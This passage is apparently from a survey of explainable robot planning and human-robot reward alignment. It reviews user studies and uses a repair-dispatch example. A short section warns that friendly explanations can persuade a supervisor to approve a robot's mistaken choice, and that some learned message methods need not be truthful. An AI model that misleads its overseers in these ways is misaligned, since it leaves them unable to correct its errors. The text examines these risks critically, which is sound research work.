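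Other recent systems use large language models to write the explanations. *Mind the Prompt* (2026) describes COMPASS, which treats a user's cognitive skill levels as the hidden state of a POMDP. A neural network predicts these levels, and the POMDP's policy decides which elements go into the language model's prompt. The user accepts or rejects each explanation. Acceptance is easy to collect, but a person can accept an explanation without understanding it.

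*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) uses a language model instead of an explicit model of the person. The language model reads the user's question and the robot's knowledge base, and predicts where the user's and the robot's views of the world differ. The designer doesn't have to list comprehension features or user types in advance, and the differences can include simple facts such as where an object is. But the robot has to wait for a question, and the language model predicts a single difference without a probability, which the robot would need to decide whether an unprompted explanation was worth the interruption.

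## What studies with people have found

Kraske and colleagues did not test their 2023 method on people, so the closest evidence comes from experiments with related methods. These experiments measured several outcomes that are easy to confuse. *Understanding* is whether a person can describe the robot's priorities or predict its actions, and *performance* is whether the person makes better decisions. *Trust* is willingness to rely on the robot, and *liking* covers judgements such as how helpful or pleasant it seems. A supervisor might like the message about valuing location 1 at 70%, trust the dispatcher more because of it, and still approve a bad dispatch.

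### Whether a reason changes what people do

To test RARE, Tabrez and colleagues had 26 people play colour-based Sudoku with an industrial robot arm. The person and the robot worked at the same time from opposite sides of a 36-square board. Each filled the nearest three rows, so one player's choices limited the other's when they met in the middle. The person had to solve a multiplication problem between picking up a block and placing it, which gave the robot time to interrupt.

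In one group of ten, the robot warned people that a block would make the game impossible to finish. In another group of ten, it also named the rule that somebody would have to break. The third group was the remaining six people, who never made such a mistake and so never heard a warning.

Afterwards, participants rated the robot on seven-point scales. Ratings of helpfulness differed between the groups (F(2,23) = 7.23, p < 0.004). People who heard reasons rated the robot as more helpful than did people who heard bare warnings (p < 0.009) or people it never interrupted (p = 0.013). They also rated it as more intelligent than did people it never interrupted (p = 0.003), but not significantly more than did people who heard bare warnings (p = 0.225). Ratings of sociability did not differ significantly (p = 0.1).

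Comparisons with the uninterrupted group mean little, because participants ended up in it by playing well, not by random assignment. The robot also never spoke to them, so they had little reason to call it helpful.

These ratings measure liking. The evidence on performance is the number of games that ended early because somebody placed a block that made the board unsolvable, which was 8 of 10 with bare warnings and 2 of 10 with reasons. Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p of 0.023, but Tabrez and colleagues report no test and had not predicted the difference. They had expected bare warnings to slow the game, not to be ignored. In the exit survey, people who had ignored the warnings wrote that they did not trust them without a reason, and some wanted the robot to be more forceful. Of the two people who lost despite hearing reasons, one had missed the warning and the other had started to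 treat the robot as a rival.

The experiment tests the effect of giving reasons, but it doesn't test how accurately RARE infers a person's reward function. The robot had learned every solution to the board in advance, so it could detect a wrong block and identify the rule it would break without estimating what the person believed. The participants had also just learned the rules and solved practice puzzles that checked their understanding. Their mistakes therefore look more like failures to think ahead than like missing parts of a reward function, and one person wrote that the robot had taught them to think of later moves. The warnings that gave a reason were also longer than those that didn't. A third kind of warning, equally long but without a real reason, would show how much the content mattered.

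### Explanations that people can act on

Wang and colleagues used an online game about scouting a foreign town to test explanations from a robot that plans with a POMDP. On each of three missions, the person had to search eight buildings. The robot scanned each building first and declared it safe or dangerous, and the person then decided whether to put on protective gear. The gear took about 30 seconds to put on and as long to take off. Entering a dangerous building without it was fatal, and the team then had to search the whole town again.

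Some participants worked with a robot that was always right. Others worked with one whose faulty camera sometimes missed gunmen, which led the robot to call a dangerous building safe. The robot either gave no explanation or gave one of three kinds: the readings from its chemical sensor and camera, those readings plus what its microphone had picked up, or its confidence, for example that it was 78% sure. The table shows the averages for the faulty robot.

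| Measure | No explanation | Two sensors | Three sensors | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability (1–7) | 4.31 | 4.28 | 6.07 | 6.15 |
| Self-reported understanding (1–7) | 3.66 | 4.46 | 5.71 | 5.51 |
| Successful missions | 52.2% | 43.0% | 93.7% | 97.0% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 91.9% |
| Decisions that followed the robot | 74.2% | 77.0% | 81.5% | 84.6% |

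On the first four measures, the three-sensor and confidence explanations did significantly better than the other two conditions. The two-sensor explanation failed because it left people unsure what to do. When a camera that may be broken has seen no gunmen, people still don't know whether to wear the gear. A microphone can also contradict the camera by picking up a hostile conversation, and the robot's confidence fell when its readings conflicted.

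The last two rows suggest that these explanations did more than make people obey the robot. A correct decision either follows a right recommendation or overrules a wrong one. Subtracting the last row from the one above it gives the share of decisions that overruled a wrong recommendation minus the share that followed one. This difference is −2.3 percentage points without explanations and +7.3 with confidence levels. When the robot was wrong, people who knew its confidence mostly overruled it, while people without explanations more often followed it.

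Explanations from the robot that was always right had no significant effect on trust, self-reported understanding, mission success or correct decisions. Wang and colleagues suggest that people who never saw the robot fail had no reason to study its explanations. The repair dispatcher is more like the faulty robot, since its planner is approximate and will sometimes recommend a poor dispatch. But a message about reward weights doesn't help the supervisor judge when to doubt the planner.

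Two features of the experiment weaken the comparison. Wang and colleagues first recruited 120 people for two conditions, one with no explanation and one with the two-sensor explanation. After this round showed little benefit, they added the other two explanations for a second round of 100 people, so participants were not randomly assigned between a useful explanation and none. They also left out 18 people with incomplete data, all from the 160 who had received explanations, so those who remained in these groups may have been unusually patient.

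The missing people cannot account for the whole effect on missions. Even if all 18 came from the 50 people who had the faulty robot and a useful explanation, and would have failed every mission, the success rate for those 50 would have been about 61%, still above the 52% for people without an explanation.

Self-reported understanding needs to be interpreted more cautiously than the performance measures. In the first round, the two-sensor explanation raised it but did not significantly improve trust, decisions or mission success. Showing confidence levels raised it by almost two points, although people cannot learn from a percentage how the robot reaches a decision. Wang and colleagues call this increase concerning, because someone given only a percentage could not work out that the camera needs repair.

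*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a large comparison of explanation types in teams of people and software agents, reports shortcomings in confidence scores and benefits from counterfactual explanations, which describe how things would have gone under different conditions. The scouting game may have suited confidence scores unusually well, because the robot's confidence dropped when it was likely to be wrong, and the person had a safe alternative.

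### How much people need to be told

In a later study, Chakraborti and colleagues tested whether people give minimally complete explanations, which make only the corrections that a plan needs, and whether people can use such explanations. In both experiments, a robot was inside a damaged building and a commander outside had an outdated map, so their models differed in where rubble blocked the way, not in rewards.

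In the first experiment, 22 people played the robot. Each explained 12 routes by marking corrections on the commander's map. Twelve participants were asked only to show that each route was possible and was the best available, and they mostly marked every difference between the two maps, whether or not it affected the route. The other ten were also told to use as little information as possible, and most of them produced minimally complete explanations. People could therefore be brief but did not try to be unless asked, at least with small maps and no time limit.

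More participants agreed that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Some added notes comparing the cost of the route with that of the alternatives, a kind of contrast that Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg later computed. Chakraborti and colleagues had trained all the participants to mark the map, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether people would choose this form of explanation unprompted.

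In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander. On each of 12 maps, the robot proposed a route and the participant judged whether it was the best one or merely workable. Before answering, they could request an explanation, which was a full list of differences, a minimally complete explanation, or a partial one that showed only that the route was possible. Participants gained 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. Higher scores brought a larger cash bonus.

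Most people who asked for an explanation then judged the route correctly. This result has no baseline, because Chakraborti and colleagues report accuracy only for cases where the participant asked, and no group had to manage without explanations. After a complete explanation, the right answer was always that the route was the best, so a participant who simply believed the robot would have scored well. The partial explanations provide some check on this, because on five of the maps they did not prove that the route was the best, and participants still tended to choose the right answer. Most participants agreed that the explanations were helpful and easy to understand. A majority strongly agreed that their trust had grown during the study, but this result has no baseline either.

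The participants' requests for explanations fitted the theory less well. Model reconciliation implies that people need an explanation when, and only when, the robot's plan is not the best one on their own map. Participants asked for one in about a third of cases where the route was already the best on their map, and did not ask in about 40% of cases where it was not. A right answer was worth 70 points more than a wrong one, so asking was worthwhile if the explanation raised the chance of being right by just over 7 percentage points. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute the unnecessary requests to the caution that the scoring encouraged, and the missing requests mainly to people's limited ability to work out the best route.

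The missing requests matter for the 2023 method, which starts only when the supervisor proposes a different action. A supervisor can have different reward weights but not notice that they favour another dispatch, in which case the planner would have no disagreement to respond to.

Soni and colleagues tested whether people benefit when a robot leaves out corrections they do not need. Forty people supervised the disaster-rescue robot. Each learned the false beliefs of one of the five user types and had to pass a short memory test on them. They then watched the robot and labelled each action as expected or unexpected. For 20 of them, the robot used these labels to estimate their type and chose messages to suit that type. The other 20 received messages intended to make the behaviour clear to any of the five types.

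| Measure | General messages | Personalised messages | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 120 s | 101 s | 0.04 |
| Actions still unexpected at the end | 1.45 | 0.65 | 0.032 |
| Final quiz, out of 4 | 2.60 | 3.45 | 0.024 |

The quiz asked which of four statements about the task were true, so guessing would score 2 on average. By that standard, people given general messages learned little. Those messages were meant to cover everybody's false beliefs, so participants may have missed the corrections relevant to them among the ones that weren't. Results were better with personalised messages on all three measures, but none of the p-values would pass a Bonferroni correction for three tests, which lowers the threshold to 0.017.

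The false beliefs were partly about rewards, so this experiment is closer to reward reconciliation than corrections to a map are. But participants had held these beliefs for only a few minutes, and Soni and colleagues had told them to accept every explanation as a correction. A dispatch supervisor who thinks the penalty at location 1 is too high may have held that view for years and have reasons for it. The experiment measured speed and understanding, not trust or liking.

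### Testing whether people understand a reward function

Most of these experiments asked people whether they understood the robot or tested them on a few facts. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, proposed four tests aimed at the reward function itself:

1. People describe in their own words which factors the robot considers and which of them matter more.
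2. They pick the relevant factors from a list that includes irrelevant ones, and give each a relative weight.
3. They look at several courses of action and choose the one the robot would consider best.
4. They demonstrate what they think the robot should do.

For the first two tests, researchers turn the answer and the true reward function each into a set of features and pairwise rankings. The score is the number of items the two sets share, divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose a dispatcher's reward function has three features, with the penalty at location 1 ranked above the penalty at location 2, and both ranked above wages. That gives three features and three rankings, or six items. Someone who names only the two penalties, in the right order, has three of the six and scores 0.5. If they name them in the wrong order, the incorrect ranking adds a seventh item and only the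 two features are shared, so they score 0.29.

These scores depend on the order of the weights, not their size. In the 2023 example, the supervisor and the planner both rank the penalty at location 1 first, so neither test would detect the disagreement that the method is supposed to explain.

The fourth test measures how much reward the person's demonstration loses:

score = 1 − ( R* − Rₕ ) / R*

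Here R* is the reward for the best course of action and Rₕ is the reward for the person's. If the best earns 100 and the person's earns 80, the score is 0.8. The formula works only when rewards are positive. In the repair problem they are all negative, so a person whose plan earned −500 when the best earned −400 would score 1.25, above the perfect score of 1. Dividing by the absolute value of R* instead gives a sensible 0.75.

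The first two tests concern the weights, and the last two concern behaviour. People can pass one pair and fail the other. In the earlier example of the two mechanical faults, a supervisor who knew every penalty could still fail the tests on behaviour.

In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), Sanneman and Shah compared a broad range of explanations, using reward functions with different numbers of features. Participants had a higher mental workload and poorer understanding when there were more features. Giving them direct information about the rewards worked well whether there were few features or many. Sanneman and Shah had expected statements about features and weights to work better in simple tasks and demonstrations to work better in complex ones, but this advantage of demonstrations did not appear as the number of features grew.

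This is evidence against the view in several of the demonstration papers that people need to see behaviour because numerical rewards are too hard to use. It also supports simply showing the supervisor the planner's penalties and wages. However, full or nearly full information came with a higher workload. *Abstractions*, which combine several features into a broader one, were the next most effective approach. With complex reward functions, they were associated with a lower workload and better ratings from participants. For instance, a firm with fifty locations could tell its supervisor that hospitals count for more than offices instead of listing fifty penalties.

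Grouping features in this way loses information. If two hospitals have penalties of 250 and 150, a supervisor who hears only "hospitals" will misjudge at least one of them. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2023) calls this loss distortion and tests how it relates to people's understanding, using a navigation task and a task of collecting coloured samples. More complex explanations were associated with higher workload, and distortion was significantly correlated with people's understanding of the features. Distortion was also correlated with their understanding of the robot's behaviour in the navigation task, but not in the colour task, where the explanations were harder to visualise. In the published version, Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2024) propose generating abstractions automatically by balancing the information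 they carry against their complexity. The colour task result suggests that this method could improve people's knowledge of the weights without improving their predictions.

Another approach is to divide the value of each action among the types of reward it will bring. The dispatcher would have a bar for each term φᵢμᵢ, showing how much of a dispatch's value comes from penalties at each location and how much from wages. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) tested such bars with 124 people, using a simple strategy game. One group saw the bars, one saw maps of what the software agent was attending to, one saw both, and a control group saw neither. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly more accurately than the control group. If the result carries over, a dispatcher that shows its expected costs should probably also show which fault readings it is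 relying on.

### Letting people choose their own examples

An explainer has to guess what the person doesn't know, but it can also let them ask. Qian and Unhelkar (2022), in *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents*, built a teaching system that combines the two. It measures a learner's knowledge as the fraction of states in which they would correctly predict the robot's action:

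K = (1/|S|) Σ 1[ π_R(s) = π_U(s) ]

Here π_R is the robot's policy, π_U is the policy the person expects, and each term in the sum is 1 if the two policies agree in state s and 0 otherwise. The system starts with 24 to 32 candidates for the policy the person expects, generated by shuffling the robot's reward weights among its features. It then chooses examples with Monte Carlo tree search, the family of methods that includes POMCP. The root of the tree is the person's assumed belief over the candidates, each branch is an example of the robot's behaviour, and the next node is the person's assumed belief after seeing that example. The search can therefore choose an example that prepares the person for a later one, whereas the earlier method of Huang and colleagues always chooses the best next example.

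Twenty-four people learned about three simulated robots, one for rescue, one for navigation and one for recycling. Each person used a different teaching method for each robot, with up to 25 examples. In the *direct* method, Huang and colleagues' algorithm chose all the examples. In the *custom* method, people set up situations themselves and saw what the robot would do. In the *hybrid* method, they chose how many examples to set up themselves and how many to take from the tree search. Afterwards, participants predicted the robot's action in 20 situations and ranked its objectives.

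Participants predicted 75% of the actions correctly on average. The teaching method had no significant effect on their predictions (p = 0.17) or their rankings (p = 0.22). It did affect how they rated the learning experience (p = 0.049), so the evidence is stronger for an effect on how much people liked the teaching than on how well they understood the robot. Qian and Unhelkar nevertheless conclude that the hybrid method outperforms the direct one, citing its higher average scores for all three robots. The largest difference was for the recycling robot (90% compared with 68%), but only eight people learned about that robot by each method.

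No participant was taught with the tree-search examples alone, so the experiment cannot show whether planning the lessons ahead helped. People who chose every example themselves did about as well as those who used the hybrid method, which suggests that the search added little to what people learned from their own choices. Of the 24 participants, 92% rated the custom examples as important to their learning.

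Many people found the navigation robot the hardest to understand, although it had only 400 possible states and the recycling robot had about 80,000. The navigation robot sometimes drove backwards, which people did not expect. To identify where explanations are needed, a planner should therefore look for conflicts with people's expectations rather than for complexity.

A dispatcher could easily offer custom examples, because online tree search can plan from any belief the supervisor describes. For example, the supervisor could ask what the planner would do if the customer at location 2 were out, and the planner could compute the answer without estimating anyone's reward weights. Supervisors may also have to judge changes to a policy, as well as predict single actions. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) addresses whether people can tell that an agent's policy has improved after they have given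 it feedback.

### Choosing the moment to explain

A person chooses when to ask for a custom example, but a robot that explains things unasked has to choose the moment itself. *Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming* (Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues, 2023) proposed a rule for this. In the study's task, a person searches a maze for hidden treasure while drones fly ahead with noisy sensors. The system uses the drones' readings to update a map of probabilities and recommends a route based on it. A new reading can suddenly change the recommendation, which may puzzle someone already following the old one.

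The rule estimates the value of an explanation from two mismatches. D is the difference between the reward the system expects from its new route and the reward the person expects from theirs. T measures how far the routes differ on the ground:

T = Σ δ^distance

The sum runs over the squares that lie on one route but not the other, distance is how far each is from the person, and δ is a number below 1 that makes distant squares count for less. The value of explaining is then

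V = max( w₁D, w₂T, w₃D + w₄T )

where the designer sets the four constants. The system explains the change when V is greater than the cost of interrupting.

Suppose δ is 0.9, w₂ is 1, the penalty for an interruption is 4, and the expected rewards are the same. If the two routes separate immediately, so that each has three squares the other lacks at distances of 1, 2 and 3, T is 4.9 and the system gives its explanation. If they separate only later, with those squares at distances of 7, 8 and 9, T is 2.6 and the system waits for now. Unlike the POMDP approach to interruptions, this rule doesn't look ahead to what the person might do after hearing the explanation, but it takes very little computation.

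Luebbers and colleagues examined the rule in a case study with ten graduate students in robotics and human-computer interaction. The students watched recordings of three games that differed in when the system explained its recommendations. Their feedback can show which timing seems sensible to people who know the field, but not whether good timing improves decisions, because the students did not play and the explanations did not interrupt their own work. A separate online study compared four kinds of explanation content. Some contrast the new route with the old one, and others show the probabilities of finding treasure in different places. For a planner that cannot observe the state, showing these probabilities would reveal the belief behind a recommendation, which reward weights alone leave out.

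The rule also relies on the convenient assumption that the person's reward function is whatever the system last told them, so D and T measure how much the system's own recommendation has changed since then. A dispatcher using the rule would explain itself to a repairperson it redirected because of a new fault reading, but not to a supervisor who had disagreed about location 1 from the start, as long as its recommendation stayed the same.

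## Changing the robot instead of the person's view of it

The person who wrote a planner's reward function may have made a mistake, yet most explanation methods assume that when the planner and its supervisor disagree, the supervisor's view should change. Suppose a clerk at the repair firm swapped two penalties, and the customer who charges 250 for a late repair is actually at location 2. The supervisor knows the customers and proposes sending one repairperson there. The 2023 method would still infer that the supervisor undervalues location 1, because it uses the planner's weights as its reference and never tests them. A clear and friendly message could then persuade the supervisor to approve the worse dispatch.

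### When an explanation defends a mistake

Sreedharan and colleagues build the same assumption into their definition of an explanation for MDPs. An explanation corrects only the person's model, to match the robot's, so a complete explanation works just as well when the robot's reward function has two penalties swapped as when it is correct.

They consider explanations of whole policies especially relevant when a system and its user are trying to agree on what to do, as in decision support. The dispatcher fits that description, but two parties can't really reach an agreement if only one of them can change. They also note that people tend to prefer explanations that fit their existing beliefs. A short explanation that leaves most of those beliefs unchanged may therefore be easy to accept even when it justifies an error.

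Deception is a separate risk because the version of their method that learns from people's labels does not require its messages to be true. One way to address this is to control where the messages come from. In Sreedharan and colleagues' setup, each message represents values in the robot's own model, so a designer who follows that setup will not list any false messages about the robot.

Copying values from the planner's model ensures only that the robot reports that model accurately. "The penalty at location 1 is 250" would match the planner's reward function even if the contract set a different penalty. The 2023 message is even more open to error, because its claim that the supervisor values a penalty at 70% is a guess, and copying the planner's values cannot make it true. The planner could at least help the supervisor check the planner's figure by naming its source, such as the contract.

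### Acting as the observer expects

A robot can avoid some disagreements by doing what the person already expects, which researchers call explicable behaviour. Gong and Zhang (2022), in *Explicable Policy Search*, trade this off against the robot's task reward:

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ] − λ D( p_R ‖ p_H )

Here p_R is the probability of each sequence of states and actions under the robot's policy, p_H is the probability the person would assign to that sequence, and λ is the weight given to the person's expectations. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions match and grows as the robot more often does things the person considers unlikely.

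The robot doesn't know p_H. It could try to learn the person's beliefs about the dynamics and the policy they expect, but Gong and Zhang show that one learned function can replace both. They show people pairs of short clips and ask which behaviour was more expected. They learn a score for each state and action from the answers, and add it to the task reward along with two terms that reward randomness. A repair firm would probably not want one of these terms, because it draws the robot towards parts of the environment where outcomes are more random, since its choices matter less there and are less likely to look wrong.

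The tests of the method used four simulated navigation tasks, in which reaching the goal earned a reward of 100 and the simulated person had a false belief about the terrain. The table compares the method's average task return with that of a standard learning algorithm that ignores the person's expectations.

| Task | The person's false belief | Explicable policy | Standard policy |
|---|---|---|---|
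| 1 | The robot is likely to fall into a pit if it passes close by | 95.5 | 97.5 |
| 2 | The same, with a different layout | 94.1 | 95.7 |
| 3 | The robot slips on ice and copes well with sand (in fact it gets stuck on sand) | 96.8 | 94.5 |
| 4 | The robot slips on ice and copes well with sand (in fact sand is passable but costly) | 92.4 | 93.3 |

In three tasks, the explicable policy's return was 1% to 2% lower than the standard policy's. In task 3 it was slightly higher, probably because of variation in training. In that task the robot crossed the ice, against the person's expectations, because getting stuck would have lowered its return too much. In task 4 it took the sandy road. Gong and Zhang tuned λ by hand, so a less carefully chosen value might lower the return more.

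The published explicability scores are harder to interpret. The score is defined as minus the divergence, so it cannot be above 0, but the paper lists values as high as 94.9. These values closely follow the task returns and probably include them.

#### A case where people expected the wrong thing

Gong and Zhang also tried the method on a simulated car that had to react when the car in front slowed suddenly. Sleet on the road made braking work poorly, but 12 of the 14 people who supplied valid training data expected it to work well. A car trained only on people's expectations braked, stayed in its lane and came dangerously close to the car in front. A car trained only on the task reward changed lanes at once. The explicable car braked first, as people expected, and then changed lanes.

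New participants rated the cars from 1 to 10. Across the 11 valid responses, the explicable car averaged 7.6, the car trained on expectations 5.9, and the car trained on the task reward 5.0. The ratings differed overall (p = 0.037), but Gong and Zhang report no tests between pairs of cars, and they treat the 33 ratings as independent although each person gave three. The dangerous car had a higher average than the one with the most efficient manoeuvre. A robot that changed its rewards whenever people disapproved could learn to drive badly on sleet.

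Explicable behaviour also leaves the disagreement unresolved. In the invented dispatch example, the supervisor's proposal (2, 1) is worse than (1, 1) by 20 under the planner's reward model. If the planner's penalty for surprising the supervisor were more than 20, it would choose (2, 1) without comment. If the supervisor is right, the firm would get the better dispatch by luck, but the swapped penalties would stay in the software.

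#### When the observer sees only part of the behaviour

How strange a robot looks depends on what people can see of it. In *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025) plan for an observer with a limited view. Their robot knows the full state and everything the observer has seen, so it can calculate the observer's belief. The observer considers several goals the robot might have and the possibility that it is moving at random. At each step, the robot receives a penalty equal to the probability the observer assigns to random movement.

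Lepers and colleagues tested this in a maze with three possible goals and a single visible row. The explicable policy had a total penalty of 1.05, compared with 1.51 for a policy that only minimised travel, and both had a travel cost of 0.13. Under the explicable policy, the robot went straight to a visible cell that made sense for all three goals, then took the quickest way to the real one.

The robot's travel cost rose more when it revealed *which* goal it was heading for. It returned to a visible cell several times to do this, which raised the cost from 0.13 to 0.15 for one goal and from 0.11 to 0.18 for another. All these figures come from simulations in which the observer reasons exactly as the robot assumes.

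The framework would need changes for the repair problem, where the planner itself cannot observe the faults. But the maze result suggests using explicability to choose between actions of nearly equal value. If both repairpeople are equally likely to fix a fault and their wages differ by 1, the dispatcher can send the one the supervisor expects at little or no extra cost.

### Using the disagreement to correct the robot

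A disagreement can also be evidence about what the robot's rewards should be. *In Situ Bidirectional Human-Robot Value Alignment* (Yuan et al., 2022) describes a game in which both sides learn. A team of robot scouts explores a map for a human commander, who knows how much each goal matters, such as saving time or collecting resources. The scouts infer these values from the commander's feedback and explain their decisions along the way. The game's rules make the commander's values the correct ones, whereas a dispatch supervisor's values could be wrong.

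*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) considers how a person writes a reward function. They choose rewards that they think will produce the behaviour they have in mind, but they may misunderstand how the robot or its surroundings work. The paper defines a reward function as misspecified if the robot's best policy under it does not meet that person's expectations. Its algorithm infers what expectations could have led to the written rewards, then works with the user to find out which ones they hold. For example, a manager who set a penalty of 250 may have expected that no fault at location 1 would ever last three timesteps. The planner could ask about that expectation instead of assuming that 250 is correct.

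Three newer studies test whether people teach a robot better when it tells them about its understanding. In two of them, the robot told people what it had misunderstood. This clearly improved the rewards the robot learned in one study, but in the other, the rewards improved only when the robot also changed how it weighted people's demonstrations. In the third study, the robot told people what it already knew, and the benefits were small.

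### Asking for demonstrations of a neglected feature

Somebody who teaches a robot to carry a mug of coffee may concentrate on keeping it upright and pay little attention to how close it passes to a laptop. From the demonstrations alone, the robot cannot tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or simply neglected it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* expresses this by giving each feature its own level of attention κ:

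P(τ) ∝ exp( Σ κᵢ φᵢ βᵢ(τ) )

Here τ is a demonstration and βᵢ(τ) is the total of feature i over it. If κᵢ is 0, every value of the weight φᵢ fits the demonstrations equally well. The algorithm, called ASQ, then works as follows:

1. It measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations. A feature that people attend to should vary little.
2. It compares this variation with simulated demonstrations in which the demonstrator either optimised the feature or ignored it.
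3. It uses Bayes' rule to find the most probable set of neglected features. A language model first removes features that seem irrelevant to the task.
4. It tells the person which features it is uncertain about and asks for new demonstrations that focus on them.
5. It fits the reward weights with κ low for the neglected features in the original demonstrations and high in the new ones, and the other way round for the other features.

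In simulation, a robot arm started with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, then received up to five more demonstrations. When one feature was neglected, ASQ recovered the true rewards better than requests about randomly chosen features did. When two were neglected, the size of the advantage depended on which two.

The researchers then asked 12 people to guide a real robot arm by hand. Each person worked under three conditions: the robot asked for demonstrations without comment, first showed how it would do the task, or named the feature it was uncertain about. It always named the right feature, so the study did not test step 3. The table shows how much the new demonstrations changed the quality of the learned rewards, where a change of 1 would span the full range from the worst test trajectory to the best.

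| What the robot did before asking | How it weighted the demonstrations | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | All alike | −0.018 |
| Showed its current behaviour | All alike | −0.016 |
| Named the feature | By feature, as in step 5 | +0.021 |
| Named the feature | All alike | −0.017 |

The third row is significantly better than the first two (p < 0.001), but the last row suggests that most of the difference comes from the feature weighting. When the researchers applied this weighting to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.183). The explanation does give the robot a reason to use the weighting, since the robot has just asked the person to attend to that feature and would otherwise be guessing.

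The explanation also changed how people demonstrated. After watching the robot's behaviour, they often misidentified the problem. With the explanation, almost all reported emphasising the feature it mentioned, and they became less consistent on the others. But the average distance from the laptop barely changed, at 0.380 with the explanation and 0.378 without guidance. Some people took "uncertain about distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance, and others as a request to stay as far away as possible. The explanation named a feature without specifying what the robot needed to learn about it. The 2023 message at least includes the direction in which the two sides differ.

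Workload did not differ significantly between the conditions. Five people preferred the explanation, five preferred seeing the robot's behaviour, and two preferred no guidance.

### Asking for comparisons instead

Someone who struggled to demonstrate a feature the first time may struggle again. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), from the same team, the robot instead shows the person two trajectories and asks which is better. Before asking, it adjusts its probability distribution over the reward weights. It keeps what it learned from the demonstrations about the features the person attended to, discards what it inferred about the neglected ones, and sets the weights of irrelevant features close to zero. It then picks the pair whose comparison should reduce its uncertainty the most, usually one that differs in the neglected features.

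In simulations across 20 combinations of tasks and neglected features, this *informed prior* improved the learned rewards by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with standard preference learning. The largest gain for a single combination was 30.8%, after four questions.

Merker and colleagues also tested an explanation that asks people to focus on the neglected feature when they compare the trajectories. In simulation, adding it to the standard method made that method perform worse. With the informed prior and one neglected feature, the explanation helped at first, but performance then declined. The simulated people followed the instruction literally and ignored everything else, so their answers did not show how the neglected feature should trade off against the others. In the repair problem, a supervisor who compared two plans only by late repairs at location 1 would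 always choose the plan with fewer of them, whether the penalty was 250 or 25, so those choices could not settle a disagreement about the size of the penalty.

Results were better with real people, in a study where twelve participants answered ten questions on each of two tasks under four conditions, with or without the informed prior and with or without the explanation. Both additions significantly improved the learned rewards (p < 0.001 for each), and the explanation helped more when the robot also used the informed prior (p = 0.002). Used alone, the two additions helped by about the same amount.

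The explanation made the questions easier to answer and their purpose easier to understand. It also lowered the average workload score from about 25 to 17 out of 100. But people did not rank the conditions with explanations significantly higher. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, the trade-off that the simulated people ignored. Each task had only ten questions, too few to show whether performance would eventually decline as it had in simulation.

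The explanation again named the correct feature every time. The method also changes how the robot interprets people's answers, by assuming that they considered only that feature. The study did not test this assumption separately from the explanation. The effects are large for a study of 12 people, but it used only one simulated scene, a table with a mug, a laptop and a person beside it.

### Telling the teacher what the robot already knows

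If several supervisors correct the dispatcher on different shifts, none of them knows everything it has learned. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2027) studies this problem with a robot that learns from comparisons chosen by its teachers. A robot that chooses its own questions can expect to rule out at most half of the possible reward weights with each answer, since it doesn't know what the answer will be. A teacher who knows the right weights can choose a comparison that rules out more, but may choose one that covers something the robot already learned from another teacher.

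Mirenzi and Admoni call the gap between the robot's belief and the teacher's idea of that belief *drift*, and measure it in bits:

drift = log₂( share the teacher thinks is left / share really left )

Suppose the robot has narrowed the possible weights to an eighth of the original range, but a teacher who missed some lessons thinks half the range is left. The drift is log₂(0.5/0.125) = 2 bits, which means the robot has learned the equivalent of the answers to two perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions that the teacher doesn't know about.

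To reduce drift, the robot shows the teacher two examples and marks the one it already believes is better. Mirenzi and Admoni have the robot estimate the teacher's view of what it knows and choose the pair that rules out the largest outdated part of that view, rather than a pair that summarises the robot's average belief. They call this a ToM-2 statement, for second-order theory of mind, and it builds on the work of Callaghan and colleagues. The robot may choose only statements that rule out nothing in its own belief, so it cannot tell the teacher something it doesn't believe. The learned labelling model lacks this safeguard.

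In simulations with four teachers taking turns, the number of lessons needed to reach a set level of accuracy grew in proportion to the number of reward features. A robot that asked its own questions needed about 1.6 lessons per feature, and one whose teachers always knew its belief needed 0.8. Drift raised the 0.8 figure to 1.1, and ToM-2 statements lowered it to 0.95. Statements of the robot's average belief helped with 10 features but not with 20 or more.

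Mirenzi and Admoni then asked people to teach a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate, and analysed data from 101 of them. Each participant took turns with a simulated co-teacher whose lessons they could not see. The robot's final weights were closer to the true ones when it made ToM-2 statements than when it made no statements (p = 0.006) or stated its average belief (p = 0.018). Both effects were small (0.30 and 0.24 standard deviations of the within-participant differences).

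The final weights also reflect the co-teacher's lessons. During the participants' own turns alone, improvement was still greater with ToM-2 statements than with no statements (p = 0.038), but did not differ significantly from improvement with statements of the average belief (p = 0.476). People may therefore benefit from hearing the robot's beliefs, but gain little more when the robot tailors the message to them.

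### Deciding which side should change

In all three studies, the researchers told or showed participants what the robot should do, so the person was right by design. A dispatcher has to find out whether its own (1, 1) or the supervisor's (2, 1) is right, and several kinds of evidence could help.

| Evidence | The planner should change if | The supervisor should change if |
|---|---|---|
| Customer contracts | They give different penalties from the reward function | They confirm penalties that the supervisor had misremembered |
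| Repair records | They contradict the planner's probabilities | They contradict what the supervisor expects |
| A longer search with new scenarios | (1, 1) loses its lead | (1, 1) keeps its lead and the other evidence supports the planner |
| The supervisor's past dispatches | They consistently give location 1 less priority, and the firm agrees with this | They usually protect location 1, so this proposal looks like an oversight |
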